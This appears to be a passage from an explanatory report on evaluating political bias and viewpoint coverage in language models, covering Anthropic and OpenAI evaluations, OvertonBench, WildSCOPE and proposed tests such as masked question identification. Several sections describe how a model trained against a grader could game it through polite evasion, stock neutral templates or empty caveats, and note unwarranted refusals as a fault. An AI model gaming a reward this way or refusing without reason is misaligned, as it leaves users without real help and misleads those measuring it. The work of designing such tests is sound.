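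Graders can also mistake evasion for fairness. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, GPT-5 agreed with the main grader on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. Two graders can agree often and still share this weakness, so a developer who trains a model against such a grader should give the grader examples of polite evasion.

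OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grader model scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
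- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively when the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI reported that bias scores for its GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced the most. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, most of which had nothing to do with politics, showed signs of political bias. It says it built the evaluation to train its models as well as to test them, but it doesn't describe a reward.

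If such a score became a reward, it would still leave room for fence-sitting. The stock answer about the toll avoids all five faults because it doesn't dismiss or inflame the user, offers no opinion, covers both sides and doesn't refuse. None of those faults is a lack of information. The Decoder describes an example in which a user asks why the US pays for "endless wars" instead of healthcare or education. An answer that agreed with the criticism scored 0.67, and one that outlined several perspectives scored 0.00. That ranking is sensible, but it doesn't show how the grader would score an answer that outlined the perspectives in empty phrases. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and mainly targets how ChatGPT behaves, for example by discouraging it from acting as if it had political opinions.

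Evasion matters most when users have few other sources of help. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations, only about 0.01% of US conversations asked whom or what to vote for. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. If the toll were on the ballot, a resident might find little neutral coverage of it, and a reply that "the right choice depends on the community's priorities" would not help her decide.

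### Does every argument need a caveat?

Anthropic measures opposing perspectives by looking for "however" and "although" statements, and for answers that present the other side directly. Claude Opus 4.1 included opposing perspectives in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Anthropic rightly treats this measure as secondary to even-handedness, because a model rewarded for the count itself could add "However, critics disagree" to everything it wrote, including the councillor's speech against the toll, where the sentence would inform nobody.

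Counting perspectives also doesn't rule out slant. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, re-examines answers from a *Washington Post* test and argues that Claude and Gemini carefully present both sides but often show some preference for centre-left views. An answer can describe the objections to the toll accurately and still be slanted if it includes only the supporters' rebuttals.

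Phan and colleagues regard how often a model mentions opposing perspectives as a matter of style, largely separate from consistency. Their training barely changed this rate, which rose from 39% to 43%, while refusals fell from 4% to zero. A model can therefore become much more helpful with one-sided requests and still mention opposing perspectives about as often.

There is a good case for including some caveats, because language models can influence political opinions. Phan and colleagues cite a study of 935 US voters by Potter and colleagues, in which brief conversations with models reduced stated support for Donald Trump among about a fifth of his supporters. The councillor knows the speech is one-sided, but a resident who asks "How bad is the toll?" may think she is asking for information and take the reply as a full account. A caveat might be the only place she learns that the trial cut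 traffic by a sixth.

The caveat has to contain something the councillor can use, such as "the trial cut traffic by a sixth, so the stronger objections are about who pays", rather than just "others may see this differently". Political Consistency Training draws roughly this distinction in its reward for one-sided requests, which gives extra reward for dealing briefly with strong counterarguments and penalises offering both sides with no substance. The model could put such a point in a note after the speech, to help her prepare for questions without weakening her argument.

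A developer should also measure caveats separately for each side. A model that adds them to 80% of its arguments against the toll and none of its arguments for it has the same 40% average rate as a model that adds them to 40% of both.

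## Testing a trained model for real coverage and for templates

A reward can rise during training because the model represents more views or because it has only learned to produce what the reward measures. To distinguish the two, the designer needs a test that works differently from the reward. The most direct test of coverage is to ask people who hold a view whether they can find it in the answer.

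### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built OvertonBench on this idea. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person took three of 60 questions, so about 60 people took each one. Fifteen questions were political, such as whether to keep the death penalty. The other 45 came from the PRISM data and mostly concerned everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. For each question, participants did three things:

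1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each represented that view.
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

The votes determine the list of viewpoints. A clustering algorithm groups people who voted alike and picks the number of groups that gives the clearest separation, so the list doesn't depend on how a language model would group opinions. On average, participants approved 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups reflect real differences, although they overlap.

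An answer covers a viewpoint if the group that holds it gives the answer an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". If $W(x)$ is the set of viewpoints on question *x*, and $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the set that the model's answer covers, then

$$\text{Coverage}(\mathcal{M},x)=\frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y\in W(x)}\mathbf{1}[y\in\mathcal{M}(x)]$$

The model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. Suppose 60 residents rate one answer about the toll:

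| Group | People | Average rating | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge everyone, for cleaner air | 30 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Charge, but exempt night workers | 12 | 4.1 | Yes |
| No charge for using a public street | 15 | 3.2 | No |
| No charge until there is a night bus | 3 | 2.4 | No |

The answer covers two of the four groups, so its coverage is 0.50. A weighted score, which counts each group by its size, gives 42/60, or 0.70. If a better passage about the hospital raised the last group's rating to 4, the ordinary score would rise by 0.25 and the weighted one by only 0.05. The ordinary score is therefore more useful to a designer who worries about small groups.

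That score can also depend on very few people. On universal basic income, DeepSeek V3's answer covered one of six groups, and that group contained 1.7% of the participants, or one person in about 60. The method counts any view that participants hold, reasonable or not.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. When a view counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score was still only 0.69. The ranking depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini scored best on the political questions and second worst on the others, while DeepSeek V3 scored worst on the political questions and best on the others.

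Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement within groups rather than from missing views. If six people in a group of ten rate an answer 5 and the other four rate it 2, the average is 3.8 and the view counts as missing, although most of the group felt well represented. This may explain why, on the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than a model would by covering only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that people in large groups often disagree about whether an answer represents them.

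### A judge in place of the participants

Developers can't recruit a thousand people every time they change a model, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings on the political questions. For each prediction, it received the participant's written view and that person's ratings of the seven other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the seven other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini improved only slightly on that average.

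The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between automated and human scores. The researchers calculated it by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time and ranking all eight models again. The other seven kept their human ratings, so most of the ranking could hardly change. Ranking the models by all eight predicted scores and comparing that with the human ranking gives a correlation of only about 0.26, largely because the automated judge put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people put it seventh.

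The researchers recommend using the automated judge as a first filter, then running a human study of the finalists. The judge picked three of the four models that people scored highest, while a random choice would pick two on average. This improvement is modest, so the automated score is not a substitute for human participants.

Coverage scores from different judges aren't comparable. When Fu and colleagues measured coverage of their reference views with two different classifiers, Modular Pluralism scored 31.4 with one and 60.3 with the other.

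### Views from online discussions

Existing online discussions are another source of what people think. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildSCOPE, a dataset of about 1,200 Reddit threads from communities about economics, politics and personal conflicts. The paper's scoring method, PluralEval, groups comments that express similar opinions. The researchers then ask a model to give, in one reply, a number of opinions that people might hold, and a judge model matches these to the groups.

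Suppose a thread about the toll contains eight groups of opinions, and the model lists ten opinions. Seven of the ten match a group, but some match the same one, so they cover only five groups. Coverage, which PluralEval calls recall, is 5/8, or 0.63. Validity, which it calls precision, is 7/10, or 0.70. Padding the list lowers precision but not the OvertonScore. However, precision also falls when the model lists a real view that nobody in the thread posted.

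Models covered fewer views when the user revealed a belief. In a related test, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions about a personal conflict. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral user and 71.2% when the user had stated a belief. A designer should therefore test prompts with and without a stated opinion.

The judge matches opinions too generously to detect templates. In replies to reviewers, Mundada and colleagues report that it agreed with people on 80% of 100 pairs, and that most of its errors were matches between opinions that shared a topic but differed subtly. The researchers have also not checked whether people find high-scoring answers more pluralistic. In tests on *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from the debate site Kialo and from Reddit, models also overestimated the number of viewpoints and misread concessions, such as "the toll would clean the air,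 but it is still unfair".

Both benchmarks also depend on who took part. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the views its collection process captures. A nurse who sleeps during the day may be missing from both the online thread and the council meeting.

### Answers that look neutral

Political scientists have also measured whether readers see an answer as slanted. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall in which more than 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

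The neutral answers were also more likely to contain words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". The stock answer about the toll uses similar words, so a reward for low perceived slant could easily teach a template. An answer with these words can still have substance, since one neutral answer about the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides. But a designer can't tell whether an answer has substance from readers' sense of its neutrality.

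Neutrality also doesn't ensure coverage. For seven models that appeared in both studies, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that those with less perceived slant tended to cover fewer views (correlation −0.41). With so few models, this could be chance.

A simpler measure is how often a model gives both sides. In a 2026 test by the *Washington Post*, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument in 80%. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* puts Claude at 57% for both sides and Grok at 27%, yet it calls Grok one of the two most balanced models. Grok gave only the left-leaning argument in 40% of its answers and only the right-leaning one in 33%, so it was fairly balanced overall even though most of its answers gave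 one side.

The format of the test probably exaggerated these differences. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* objects that the models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and reports that ChatGPT usually gave both sides under realistic conditions. A model can mention two sides in 30 words but can hardly explain either. In the automated version of OvertonBench, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest coverage of eleven models, at 0.188. The versions, questions and judges differ, so this only hints that a model may nearly always give both sides and still leave out many people's views.

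### Keeping the test separate from the reward

If OvertonBench's automated score were used as the reward, it would stop being good evidence of coverage. The policy could learn the views that matter for these 60 questions without learning to find views on others. It could also learn which phrases the judge overrates. Testing on new questions would reveal the first problem but not the second, because the same judge would overrate the same phrases.

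Using a test to choose among finished models also weakens it. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions, and the judge model's score for each has an independent error of about 0.05, roughly the size of Gemini's errors. On average, the highest score will be about 0.09 too high, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the eight models in the human study. The developer can use one set of questions and a judge model to choose a version, but should keep a second set, with human raters, for the final test.

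### Six tests and the failures they detect

No single score detects every failure, and an average could hide one. A designer could instead run six tests and report each result separately.

| Test | Failure it detects | Evidence for the test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: holders of each view rate the answer | Missing views | Human study with 60 questions |
| Fidelity: the same people judge the description of their view | Caricature or vagueness | Studies of approval for whole answers, not for single descriptions |
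| Weight: the model answers settled questions | False balance | Expert standards, with good agreement on neutrality but less on individual claims |
| Masked identification: a judge guesses the question from the answer | Template collapse | A related test on agents' reasoning, none on contested questions |
| Spread: the model answers each question many times | Mode collapse or unstable coverage | Survey comparisons, with weaker evidence for free text |
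| Steerability: the model argues each side on request | Loss of a view even when users ask for it | Experiments on everyday dilemmas and survey questions |

The masked test in this form is a new proposal, as is the combination of all six. The fidelity test also needs validation.

A person can find her view in an answer and still reject how it is described. Suppose an answer says that "night staff put their wallets before clean air". A nurse might rate it 4 for coverage because it includes her opposition, but she wants cleaner air and objects only because she has no bus. To test fidelity, the designer would show her just this passage and ask whether she would accept it as a statement of her view. The designer also has to recruit night staff deliberately, because if they are 2% of the city, a random sample of 60 residents will include about one of them.

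**Weight on settled questions.** OvertonBench can't detect false balance about facts, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues excluded questions that depend on factual recall. A separate test set should pair settled questions with value questions on the same subject, as the training prompts about vaccines do. Both neutral and sceptical users should ask each question.

How a designer measures the spread of views depends on the kind of pluralism they want. For Overton pluralism, they measure how often each view appears in a single answer, because most people read only one. A view that appears in three answers out of ten is missing for most readers, even though a score pooled across answers would count it. For distributional pluralism, they compare each view's share of the answers with its share in the population. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* describes a study by Majer and colleagues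 that compared models' book reviews with equally large samples of human reviews. Equal sample sizes matter because a larger sample will usually contain more views by chance.

To test steerability, the designer asks the model for the best case on each side of a question and counts a success only if it argues both well. People who hold each view can judge the arguments, and paired prompts can show whether the model treats the two sides alike. The designer should also run the test on the model from before the diversity training, since some gaps may predate that training. *POW* (2025), an audit of political positions, found that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian views, or for views that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal. Most would argue for left-liberal views more extreme than their own default.

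### Guessing the question from a masked answer

The masked test applies the idea behind the mutual-information measure to contested questions, but gives an answer no credit for naming its topic. It could work as follows:

1. The designer chooses 20 contested questions of a similar kind, such as local charges and rules, and collects five answers to each.
2. A program replaces the topic and its stated aim with neutral words, so that "the toll would reduce congestion" becomes "the policy would achieve its aim".
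3. A person or a judge model reads each masked answer and picks the question it belongs to from the list of 20. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

The result depends on which words the program masks. If it leaves "congestion" in place, even the stock answer will show which question it was written for. If it also masks "hospital" and "bus", it removes the details that make a good answer specific. The designer should therefore choose the list of masked words before seeing any answers, and include only words that almost any answer to the question would need.

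Here is an invented comparison of two models on 20 such questions. The figures are made up to show how the test would work.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, as rated by holders of the views | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Masked answers matched to the right question | 8 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

After masking, a typical sentence from Model A reads, "The policy could weigh more heavily on people with low incomes, which some residents consider unfair." One from Model B reads, "Hospital staff on the late shift would pay every time, since the first bus leaves after they finish."

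The two models can have the same coverage because each participant rates answers one question at a time. The nurse reads about unfairness to people with low incomes in Model A's answer, recognises her concern and gives the answer a 4. She can't know that the same sentence appears in Model A's answers about parking permits and library fines. The masked test reveals the repetition, because eight correct matches out of 100 is hardly better than guessing.

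Model B's result doesn't yet prove quality, because invented details would also make its answers easy to identify. Someone has to fact-check a sample of the answers. The test should also leave out settled questions, because a short, correct answer to one may contain only words that the program masks.

Before relying on the test, a designer should run it on two sets of answers of known quality. One set would be written by people who know the city, and the other made by filling in a fixed template for each question. If the judge can match only 30% of the human answers, the masking removes too much or the questions are too alike, and a low score for a model would mean little. If the judge can match many of the template answers, the masking leaves too much in place.
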